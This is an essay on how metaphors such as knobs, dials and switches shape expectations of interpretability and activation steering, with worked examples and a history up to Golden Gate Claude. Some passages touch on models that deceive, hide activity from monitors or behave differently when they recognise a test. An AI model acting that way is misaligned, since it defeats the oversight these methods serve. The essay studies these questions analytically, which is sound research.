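# How Control Metaphors Shape Expectations about Interpretability as a Safety Tool

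## Interpretability, steering and what a metaphor does

Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Today it mainly studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of its methods also let researchers change what a model does by altering its internal workings while it runs. Researchers, companies and journalists often describe these changes with control metaphors, such as turning a knob, moving a slider or flipping a switch. These metaphors matter for AI safety because developers hope to use interpretability to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour, and a person who pictures a knob may expect more control than the method gives. Whether people form that expectation, and whether it has consequences, are empirical questions.

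### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation as a shared channel that the parts of each layer read, compute something from and add their results back to. An activation is therefore the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far.

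Researchers who tried to match single neurons, the model's smallest computing units, to concepts often found one neuron responding to several unrelated things. Many now look for directions instead. A direction is a list of numbers, as long as the activation, that describes a pattern across all the activation's entries. Researchers call a direction or a unit a feature once they have matched it to a concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that altering the feature should change the associated behaviour.

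This way of working relies on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that an activation is roughly a sum of features, each multiplied by its current strength. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents many more features than its activations have entries. If so, the features cannot all be independent. With three entries, for example, at most three directions can be at right angles to one another, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. Both hypotheses have support and exceptions. Some concepts, for instance, seem to fit a curved surface better than a straight line.

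A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to pull features out of activations. Its first half turns each activation into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, and its second half rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises rebuilding errors and large entries in the list, so the network learns to describe each activation with few features. The features come without names, so people, or another language model, look at the texts on which a feature is most active and infer a label, such as "flattery", from what those texts have in common.

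### Steering

To steer a model is to change its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining it. In the simplest and most common form, researchers choose a layer and add a multiple of one direction to the activation there:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has three entries, and that a researcher wants a vector for cheerfulness. The researcher runs the model on a set of cheerful texts and a set of gloomy ones and averages the activations for each. If the averages are (1.5, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), their difference is v = (0.5, 1, 0). Now a new text produces h = (2, −1, 0.5). With α = 2 the sum is

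(2, −1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0.5).

The same vector can also be used to measure how strongly the activation points in the cheerful direction, by multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the model also has a feature for formal language, with the direction (0, 1, 0), which overlaps with v in the second entry.

| Steering strength α | Activation after steering | Reading for cheerfulness | Reading for formality |
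|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1, −3, 0.5) | −2.5 | −3 |
| 0 | (2, −1, 0.5) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 |

The cheerfulness reading at the layer where the researcher intervenes rises by the same amount for every unit of α, as it would on a good dial. The formality reading also rises, although the researcher did not intend this, because the two directions overlap. Later layers process the altered list with functions that are not simple sums, so only a test can establish what happens to the output text.

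Researchers often compute the steering vector v as the difference between two averages. A refusal vector, for example, is the model's average activation on requests it refuses minus its average activation on matched requests it answers. An older variant uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Researchers can also optimise a vector until the steered model behaves as they want, or take a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic used such a feature in 2024 for Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration of a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

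*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, and is hard to undo. Prompting changes only the input. Steering changes neither the weights nor the input, and setting the steering strength α to zero immediately restores the original model. The paper uses the metaphor of a landscape rather than a control device. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

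### Reading a model and changing it

The gauge and the addition in the example above used the same vector, which makes it easy to confuse reading a model with changing it. Reading a model means using its activations to work out what it is computing, and changing it means intervening so that it computes something else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI for AI. This is a metaphor for reading, since an MRI scan doesn't treat the patient, whereas a knob is a metaphor for changing.

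A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, may rest on monitoring or on suppression. Developers might argue that a monitor would catch the model planning to deceive its users, or that they have suppressed the tendency to deceive. The monitor can raise false alarms, or miss deception because the model has learned to hide the telltale activity. Suppression can fail on inputs unlike those the developers tested, and it can damage other behaviour. Evidence that addresses one set of problems mostly doesn't address the other.

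Success at interpreting a model does not guarantee success at steering it, or the reverse. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who have found an internal mechanism and confirmed that it causes a behaviour may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, partly because other components can compensate. Successful steering is evidence that a vector influences behaviour, but it does not explain how the behaviour arises, because the vector may be acting on several features at once or through an unintended route. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked 90 sparse autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and by a measure called steering gain. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. On this measure, knowing which autoencoder was easiest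 to understand did not help in picking the best one for steering.

Ostermann and colleagues favour wider use of steering but warn that it can give "a misleading sense of understanding or control". They attribute this risk to steering itself. A control metaphor could add to the risk, and explaining how requires an account of what metaphors do.

### How a metaphor carries properties across

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. Humar (2021), in *Metaphors as models*, takes an example from Aristotle. Someone who calls Achilles a lion means that he is brave or fierce, not that he has a mane and four legs. The listener has to know which of the lion's properties are meant to apply to Achilles. This is easy because everyone already knows what a man is like. It is harder when the target is unfamiliar and most of what the listener knows about it comes from the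 metaphor.

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) explains that people match the relations they find in both domains, then project onto the target other relations from the same system in the source. Someone who thinks of electric current as flowing water will expect a thinner wire to carry less current, as a narrower pipe carries less water. These projections, called candidate inferences, can be wrong, so the person who makes them has to check them against what is known about the target. A listener who knows nothing about the inside of a language model cannot do this.

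The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties involved in an analogy into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Properties that both have, such as mass, form the positive analogy. Properties that only one has, such as the billiard balls' colour, form the negative analogy. Properties not yet known to be shared or unshared form the neutral analogy. These make a comparison useful in research, since each one is a question to investigate, but they are also where the comparison can go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

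Scientists use metaphors partly because literal terms can fall short. "Adding a scaled vector to an intermediate activation" is exact, but an outsider can't tell from it what the intervention is for. The philosopher Susan Haack holds that metaphor is useful to scientific work but not essential. Szymanski (2021), in *Words Are Essential, but Underexamined, Research Tools for Microbes and Microbiomes*, gives it a larger role, arguing that once researchers build tools around a metaphor, they more easily notice observations that fit it and ignore those that don't. With a colleague, Szymanski found that all the current computer programs for designing DNA treated genetic units like words with one meaning regardless of context. The programs have been productive, but their designs routinely fail in living cells, where context matters.

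A metaphor can suggest properties that its author did not intend. Boyd (1993), in *Metaphor and theory change*, recounts Max Black's view that a metaphor applies to its subject a whole system of "associated implications" drawn from common beliefs about the source. An engineer who calls α a dial may mean only that it is a single adjustable number, while a reader may assume that it is calibrated. Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about such names long ago, calling them "wishful mnemonics". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the standard example of a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND and comes to feel that the program understands. A slider labelled "honesty" can similarly lead users to assume that it controls the model's honesty.

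### The four links

For control metaphors to shape expectations about interpretability in a way that matters, four things must be true: people use the control words, the words suggest more than steering delivers, hearing them changes what people believe, and those beliefs change research priorities or policy. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another.

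A few quotations prove that control metaphors are in use. Showing that they are common requires counting them across a defined body of papers, company announcements or news stories, and recording who used them and when. These counts can mislead, because a writer may mention a metaphor to reject it. *DimSteer* (2026), which presents a writing tool with steering sliders, treats its controls as "interface hypotheses rather than precise semantic knobs", but a search for "knob" would still count that sentence.

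To judge whether the words lead readers to expect too much, we need to compare what readers take them to mean with what steered models do. Experiments can test the models by varying α over many inputs and measuring the intended change, off-target effects and coherence, meaning how far the text stays fluent and sensible, but learning what readers understand requires asking them. In the user study for *DimSteer*, participants generally found the sliders' labels descriptive and the adjustments predictable, but were less sure that a slider changed only what its label named. Thirteen of the 16 did not rely on the labels alone and opened a view that showed exactly which words had changed, a check that newspaper readers cannot make.

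An effect on belief is the hardest of these to isolate, because people usually meet the metaphor together with a demonstration, and an impressive demonstration could produce the same belief by itself. The cleanest evidence is a randomised experiment in which two groups get the same facts in different words, as psychologists have done with metaphors for crime. Evidence that people misunderstand a tool does not show that the metaphor misled them. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports on users of a tool whose steering setting ran from −1, which removed a feature's activation, to 1, which doubled it. Only one participant understood this; four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought it was fine-tuning. But no comparison group used the tool under a different description, so the study cannot show whether the wording caused the confusion. All the participants also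 corrected the model's two faults, so misunderstanding the mechanism did not stop them from using it.

Evidence that a metaphor affected priorities or policy would have to come from records of decisions, such as research agendas, funding calls, bills and hearings, ideally with interviews or drafts that reveal why people decided as they did. A metaphor in a policy document is weak evidence by itself, since the author may have chosen it after reaching the conclusion. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that language which is harmless among experts who know its limits can mislead once it moves into public debate and regulation. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than an observed case. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review, collects historical cases from several stages of technology policy. In one, describing electric cars as computers on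 wheels reportedly helped keep engineers and investment in the field after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The review also cautions that metaphors have limited influence. In a 2011 study, most participants preferred law-and-order measures even when the text called crime a virus, though the majority was smaller than when it called crime a beast. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) asserts that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be a good thing. Even if that is right, the assumption could have come from many sources other than control metaphors.

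## What "knob", "dial" and "switch" claim about a system

Physical controls differ, so their names create different expectations. A light switch has two positions, an oven dial has a printed scale, and the volume knob on an old amplifier may have no markings.

### Six properties of a good control

A well-made control has most of the following properties:

- Its label is correct. Turning the control marked "bass" changes the bass.
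- Its response is steady, so a higher setting always gives more of the labelled quantity. A calibrated control also gives equal changes for equal steps.
- It has a usable range. An oven dial stops before the temperature at which the oven would damage itself.
- It has little effect on anything else. Turning up the volume of a radio doesn't change the station.
- It has the same effect in every context. An oven set to 180 degrees reaches 180 degrees in January and in July, with bread in it or with fish.
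- It is reversible. Returning to the old setting brings back the old behaviour.

"Switch", "dial" and "knob" imply these properties to different degrees. The table gives one reading of ordinary usage, which individual speakers may not share.

| Property | Switch | Dial | Knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steady response | Two states with a clean jump between them | Yes, usually in equal steps | Yes, but not necessarily in equal steps |
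| Usable range | Both positions work | Yes, to the ends of the scale | Yes, though the user may have to find it |
| Little effect on anything else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same effect in every context | Yes | Yes, since each mark stands for a fixed value | Weakly, since people often adjust a knob by ear or eye |
| Reversible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these words, "knob" therefore implies the least about a system and "dial" the most. "Dial" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a display, as on a pressure gauge. A "deception dial" could monitor deception or adjust it.

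Steering is reversible by construction, since α can go back to zero. In a conversation, however, the steered replies remain in the model's context and can keep influencing it after the steering stops. The other five properties depend on the model and the vector, and only experiments can establish whether they hold.

Researchers can also try to build in some of these properties. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) address the problem that the same α can have very different effects with different vectors. For each vector, they measured a trait at many strengths. They then looked for an interval around zero where the score rises steeply from near its lowest value to near its highest, and relabelled the ends of that interval −1 and +1. For a trait they call "power", the score was flat below about −0.6 and fell again above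 about 0.5, so those strengths became the ends of the new scale. This procedure gives a usable range and a fairly steady response, at least on questions like those used to find the interval, but it doesn't make the label correct.

The paper also distinguishes pushing an activation from setting it. Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, much as opening a radiator valve adds heat to a room whatever its temperature. Setting moves each activation to a chosen position along the steering direction, as a thermostat brings a room to a chosen temperature. If two activations are at positions 1 and 4, pushing both by 2 moves them to 3 and 6, while setting both to 5 moves the first by 4 and the second by 1. Someone who calls α a dial could mean either device, but only the thermostat's marks correspond to fixed temperatures. In the paper's tests, the two methods steered about equally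 well, so setting exact positions inside the model did not clearly improve control over its answers.

### Causal specificity and how to measure it

Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for comparing controls, which they developed largely to discuss causes in biology. James Woodward gives the example of a radio, where the on/off switch determines whether a listener hears anything and the tuning dial determines which station. Both are causes of what the listener hears, but the dial is the more specific cause because it gives finer control. In the ideal case, every setting produces exactly one outcome and every outcome comes from exactly one setting.

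Woodward also calls a cause specific if it has few effects besides the one of interest, which matches the requirement that a control affect little else. He calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. This matches the requirement that a control have the same effect in every context. The radio's dial is specific but unstable in one respect, because it does nothing while the radio is off.

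Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea of fine control into a number. Their measure uses mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

Here C is the setting, E is the outcome, H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know the setting, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know it. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An experimenter has to choose the settings, because a correlation between setting and outcome doesn't show that one controls the other. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle by hand won't change the weather.

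If each setting always produces the same outcome, H(E | C) is zero and the specificity is

H(E) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The devices in the next table are illustrative, and all their settings are equally likely.

| Control | Outcomes | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way switch | On at one position, off at the other | 1 bit |
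| Eight-position dial | A different outcome at each position | 3 bits |
| Faulty eight-position dial | No effect at three positions, the wanted effect at two, nonsense at three | About 1.56 bits |

The faulty dial is a caricature of a steering vector that is too weak at low strengths and ruins the text at high ones. Its specificity is

2 × (3/8) × log₂(8/3) + (2/8) × log₂ 4 ≈ 1.06 + 0.50 = 1.56 bits.

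This is about half of what a reader might expect from a dial with eight positions, but it is still more than the switch's 1 bit. Most people would rather have the switch. The faulty dial scores higher because nonsense counts as a distinct outcome, just as the wanted effect does. If we sort the outcomes into "wanted" and "not wanted", the dial's specificity drops to about 0.81 bits. The number depends on which outcomes the person measuring chooses to treat as different.

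Causal specificity also depends on how often people use each setting, and Griffiths and colleagues show that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the settings. Suppose Woodward's radio has eight stations and is on half the time. The tuning dial then has 1.5 bits of specificity for what the listener hears, and the switch has 1 bit. While the radio stays on, the dial has 3 bits. Similarly, an operator who uses only one of the faulty dial's useless positions and one of its good ones, equally often, has a clean 1-bit switch. Ogasawara and colleagues' relabelling also changes which settings people use, by keeping them away from the harmful ones.

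Extra positions don't necessarily add control. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* discusses a dial with ten positions, five that turn a light bulb on and five that turn it off. The dial controls the bulb exactly as well as an ordinary switch. Similarly, a slider with a hundred marks may look precise but give the user only two or three distinguishable results.

The calculation leaves out several properties of a good control. If the positions of the working eight-position dial were shuffled, so that position 1 gave the loudest sound and position 2 the quietest, the dial would still carry 3 bits, although nobody could use it without a chart. A flattery dial relabeled "honesty" would have the same specificity as before. The measure also doesn't distinguish a switch from a fuse, which has two states too but can't go back once it has blown.

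The calculation accounts for context only if the experimenter includes it. For example, a two-way switch might make a model more candid when up and less candid when down in legal conversations, and do the reverse in medical ones. The switch carries 1 bit of information about the change in candor if the operator knows which kind of conversation is under way, but none if the operator doesn't know and both kinds are equally likely. A researcher who tested only legal conversations would find that the switch worked perfectly and miss that its effect reverses in medical ones.

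### When one control disturbs another

Two controls on the same system can interfere with each other and still be useful. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a model has two steering controls, a and b, which change its honesty and brevity as follows.

honesty = a + 0.4b

brevity = 0.3a + b

Turning a up by 1 raises honesty by 1 but also raises brevity by 0.3. An operator who wants honesty to rise by 1 and brevity to stay where it is has to solve

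a + 0.4b = 1

0.3a + b = 0.

The equation for brevity gives b = −0.3a. Substituting this into the equation for honesty gives 0.88a = 1, so a ≈ 1.14 and b ≈ −0.34. An engineer who knows the four coefficients can therefore build one knob that turns both controls in the right proportion and changes only honesty. Off-target effects don't make the knob metaphor wrong if they are constant and someone has measured them.

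Ogasawara and colleagues apply a correction of this kind to steering vectors that point in similar directions. They invert a small matrix built from the vectors to get coordinates in which each vector changes only one number. They used this to try to increase warmth while reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The unsteered model scored 61.5% on warmth. Ordinary steering with both vectors lowered the score to 30%, and the corrected versions lowered it to 42% or 43%. So separating the vectors only partly separated the behaviours. The researchers think warmth is to some extent intrinsically tied to sycophancy. If so, no rearrangement of the controls would fully separate them.

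A correction like the one above also fails if the coefficients change with the context. Suppose that on medical questions a affects brevity more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.3. At the old settings honesty still rises by 1, but brevity now rises by about 0.57. New settings of a ≈ 1.47 and b ≈ −1.18 would keep brevity unchanged on medical questions but change it on others. No fixed pair of settings works for both. To leave brevity unchanged in both contexts, a and b would have to satisfy 0.3a + b = 0 and 0.8a + b = 0, which is possible only if both are zero, and then honesty doesn't change either. Additional controls might let the engineer cover several known contexts, but the correction could still fail in a context that nobody has measured.

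Such variation is likely in language models. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, warn that setting a feature to the same constant may have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts. For several of the methods they compare, they therefore set the feature to a multiple of the largest feature value at that moment. With a multiple above 1, the chosen feature is the strongest whatever the text.

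Adjusting one control can also change what another does. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes this problem when researchers add steering vectors for several personality traits at successive layers. They derived each vector from the activations of an unsteered model, so once an earlier vector is active, the later ones act on activations unlike those they came from and may no longer point towards the intended trait.

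Engineers usually deal with changing conditions through feedback, measuring the result and adjusting the setting accordingly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes this for models that control robots, because a constant steering coefficient doesn't adapt as the robot's surroundings change. To steer height, for example, the method sets a target of twice the initial height and varies the steering coefficients over time to reduce the gap between the current height and the target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies control theory to language models. It treats several common steering methods as proportional controllers, which respond only to the size of the current error. Such controllers leave a lasting error, much as a heater whose output shrinks as the room warms can settle slightly below the target temperature.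 The paper replaces them with a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing.

With feedback, a single fixed setting doesn't have to work everywhere, but the feedback needs a trustworthy measurement. Honesty is harder to measure than a robot's height, and a feedback loop that relied on a poor test of honesty would steadily improve the model's performance on the test without necessarily making the model more honest.

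### A handle on behaviour and a represented concept

Of the six properties, a correct label is probably the hardest to establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that successful steering does not establish it. Suppose that adding a vector makes a model more polite, and that the effect varies with α. The experiment shows that the vector is a handle on politeness, meaning that people can use it to change how polite the model is under the tested conditions. Researchers often go further and say that the model represents politeness. That further claim is that, even without steering, the model computes something corresponding to politeness along this direction and the result helps determine what it writes.

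The argument draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers association, such as whether an activation correlates with refusals. The middle rung covers intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes the refusal rate. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one. Steering experiments provide evidence about interventions, and Joshi and colleagues hold that inferring a represented concept from that evidence requires further assumptions.

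A vector may not control the concept it is named after, for example if it works through a shortcut. A vector that makes a model say "I don't know" more often would reduce the number of false statements on a quiz. Researchers might name it the honesty vector, even though it would not affect whether the model's statements match what it has computed to be true.

The steering vector may also be one of many that work equally well, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue mathematically in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, adding a vector v with strength α changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If Jw = 0 for another vector w, then v and v + w have approximately the same effect, and large models usually have many such vectors w.

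If later layers ignore the third entry of the cheerfulness vector v = (0.5, 1, 0) from the earlier illustration, then (0.5, 1, 7) steers the model in exactly the same way, although it is almost at right angles to v. But when the two vectors are used to measure cheerfulness on the activation (2, −1, 0.5), v gives a reading of 0 and the other vector gives 3.5. A vector that works well as a knob can therefore be useless as a monitor.

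Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on two language models and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They computed vectors in two ways, one from the difference between contrasting prompts and one from the direction in which activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, yet the steered texts received similar scores. This fits the mathematical argument, but the similar scores are convincing only where both vectors changed the trait, because two vectors that had no effect would also produce similar scores.

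Joshi and colleagues list evidence that would support the stronger claim. The vector should keep working on other kinds of text, its effect should be confined to a small part of the activation space, and interventions on it should combine predictably with the model's other computations. They also reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half used language that readers could take as stronger than the method justified. They inferred the strength of each claim largely from its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so some of these cases may reflect the field's usual wording rather than overstatement.

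Some researchers would reply that being able to control a model's behavior may be enough for safety. If a vector reliably stops a model from producing dangerous instructions, it may not matter whether the model represents danger along that direction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Bhalla and colleagues treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability, and count an explanation as better if changing the feature it names changes the output accordingly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team has turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now measures progress by results on proxy tasks, which are tractable stand-ins for the problems it ultimately wants to solve. On this view, it matters little that different steering vectors can have the same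 effect, since any vector that reliably produces that effect is sufficient.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real problem. They point to steering vectors that lose their calibration on unfamiliar inputs and to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They concede that different tasks require different amounts of knowledge. Editing a single fact may require isolating a single element of the model's representation, while steering may need only the group of directions in which a concept lies.

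The reply is strongest where developers care about exactly what they measured and expect inputs like the ones they tested. A company that wants its customer-service chatbot to swear less can count swear words, and has little reason to ask what the vector represents. Safety researchers often need to know. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Suppose researchers steer a model until it stops mentioning tests, to see how it behaves when it believes a situation is real. The experiment works only if the vector suppresses the recognition itself. If the model merely stops mentioning it, the model may still behave as it does under test, and the researchers will take its good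 behaviour as evidence about real use. The two kinds of vector could score the same on the measure used to choose between them, so the safety conclusion depends on the label being correct.

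## How the control words spread: the textual record

Writers have used control words to describe the inside of AI models since at least 2017. Dated quotations can show who used the words, what they were describing, for which readers, and whether they mentioned limits nearby. The quotations are mainly evidence about the first of the four links, the claim that people use these words.

### Dials and switches before steering

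OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, published on its website in April 2017, describes a network with 4,096 units trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit, the "sentiment neuron", turned out to track whether a review was favourable. The network could also write reviews, and overwriting that unit's value changed their tone. The researchers called this "a direct dial to control the sentiment of the resulting text", but they fixed the unit at either a positive or a negative value, which is closer to using a switch than a dial.

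Further down the same page, OpenAI admits that the results were weaker on long documents and on text unlike reviews. These limits concern how well the network's units detect sentiment, and are little evidence of how well overwriting one of them controls what the network writes. A later criticism also concerns detection. In *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a system that classified reviews and found that its accuracy barely changed and sometimes improved. A hundred units chosen at random did better than the neuron alone. This undercuts OpenAI's statement that the unit contained almost all of the sentiment signal, but it doesn't refute the claim about the dial, because changing a unit can still control the sentiment of generated text even if the network doesn't need that unit to detect sentiment.

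Researchers studying image generators preferred the language of switches. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units whose activity coincided with trees, doors or other objects in a generated picture. They then tested whether the units caused the objects by "forcing sets of units on and off", where "off" meant setting the units to zero and "on" meant a fixed value chosen for that kind of object. Switching off units linked to trees removed trees from pictures of churches but left the buildings in place. They also report that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and that more trees disappeared as they switched off more units.

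The group's follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found that the effect of switching on units clearly depended on context. Switching on 20 door units could add a door to a building but did nothing to a tree. An ordinary light switch works whether or not a lamp would look natural in the room, so these units were unlike ordinary switches, though their dependence on context is convenient for an artist.

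A review from the following year, *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (2021), says the units are "used as switches" that add or remove a tree or a lamp when someone turns their activation up or down. Bau and colleagues had described something the experimenters did to the units, whereas the review described the units themselves as devices. The sentence also combines a switch with the gradual movement of a dial. A later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), returned to the verb and described the units as "forced to switch on and off".

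### Steering vectors, control vectors and sliders

"Steering" is also a control metaphor, taken from vehicles, although it is now the ordinary technical term. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts the 2022 research that coined "steering vector". Under the original, narrow definition, a vector counted as a steering vector for a particular sentence only if injecting it made the model write exactly that sentence. The researchers found such vectors for text from films, books, news and Wikipedia, using a small version of the language model GPT-2. Each vector fit a single sentence and had no intermediate settings, unlike a steering wheel. The adjustable version came from taking the difference between the averages for positive and negative sentences, a method that is now common.

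*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) brought the method closer to its present form. The October 2024 revision uses restrained terms, describing the modification of activations to "control (or steer)" outputs and calling the steering strength an "injection coefficient". Yet its abstract claims control over topic and sentiment "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". Preserving that performance is one of the six properties of a good control, but a search for "knob" or "dial" would miss the claim.

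The paper's results, reported several pages after the abstract, are more mixed than the abstract suggests. At the best layer, a wedding vector put wedding-related words into more than 90% of the model's continuations, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering toward several other topics raised their relevance by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art". Steering also made one model's text less toxic but somewhat less fluent.

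*Representation Engineering* (2023) has separate sections on "Representation Reading" and "Representation Control". In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, the blogger vgel explained the paper to programmers and wrote of a "control vector" that can be "read from or added to model activations". This description covers both uses, but the term refers only to control. The "acid trip" in the post's title, however, does not suggest fine adjustment.

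Sliders came from image generation. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, offered artists "interpretable concept sliders that enable precise control" over attributes such as age or weather. Each slider is a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the researchers train to strengthen one attribute. The user then chooses a multiplier:

W = W₀ + αΔW

Here W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the adapter's changes. The formula has the same form as the one for steering, but α scales a change to the weights instead of to the activations.

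"Precise control" is a strong phrase, but the paper accompanies it with a measurement and a known fault. To test whether a slider works as its name suggests, the researchers moved one for eye size, and the average area of the eyes in the generated faces rose smoothly to 2.75 times its starting value. They also report that a direction learned from a single pair of prompts is sometimes "entangled with other undesired attributes", so a slider for age might also change a person's race. To prevent this, they train the age slider on prompts that name various races, so that it learns to change age but not race.

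Other researchers have since extended sliders to new media, as *FreeSliders* (2025) does for audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses a similar adapter for what it calls "toggling", which means turning the lights in a picture on or off depending on whether the multiplier is positive or negative. Papers can thus describe much the same mathematical object as either a slider or a switch, depending on which values of the multiplier the user needs.

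### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the models behind its chatbot. The company's researchers had used the kind of sparse autoencoder described earlier to extract millions of features from the model's middle layer. One feature became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. A few days later, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours of access to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which it kept this feature unusually strong. Users could talk to it by clicking a bridge logo on the chatbot's website.

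Anthropic told the public that it could "tune the strength" of the features' activation "up or down". When it "turn[ed] up the strength" of the bridge feature, most replies began to mention the bridge. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars. A request for a love story produced one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The model also said that it imagined it looked like the bridge. In the announcement, Anthropic distinguished the method from fine-tuning and from a hidden instruction to play a part, calling it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

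The change was precise in that Anthropic altered one feature among millions, but its effects were much less confined. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Willison asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels and got instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the bridge. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The announcement had warned that the bridge would come up where it wasn't relevant and that the model might behave in unexpected or even jarring ways, but a reader could still easily assume that a precise change would have precise effects.

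The announcement used the language of a dial, but Anthropic chose the strength, and users could only decide whether to talk to the altered model. Their conversations, all at one setting, were vivid evidence that the feature influenced what the model wrote. But users couldn't tell from them whether half the strength would produce half as many mentions of the bridge, or whether a lower setting would have left the pretzel recipe unchanged.

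Anthropic also said in the announcement that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity and deception, and that with further research this could help make models safer. Anyone can see whether a model has mentioned a bridge, but a developer who turns down a deception feature has to show that deception is absent, even from answers that look honest. Later that year Anthropic tested feature steering on social bias, where success is also harder to judge by eye.

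Technically informed readers retold the demonstration in different words. Willison, writing for fellow developers, said that Anthropic could "boost the weight of those features". The phrase is natural English but awkward here, because steering doesn't change a model's weights. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, published a few days after the demonstration, used the researchers' own verb, "clamp", which means holding a feature at a chosen value whatever the text. "Clamp" describes what Anthropic did better than "boost" does, because it refers to setting an activation rather than pushing it.

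The lab also compared the model's behaviour to illness. Its author collected odd replies from Golden Gate Claude, presented them to another Claude model as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asked for a diagnosis. The possibilities it listed included frontotemporal dementia. Since the prompt had already mentioned dementia, this is weak evidence about the steered model. But the image of a patient who can't stop returning to one subject is very different from that of a machine with a well-made dial, and it arguably fits the conversations better. In the same post, the author worried that someone could steer a model to favour a politician, so they did take the control seriously.

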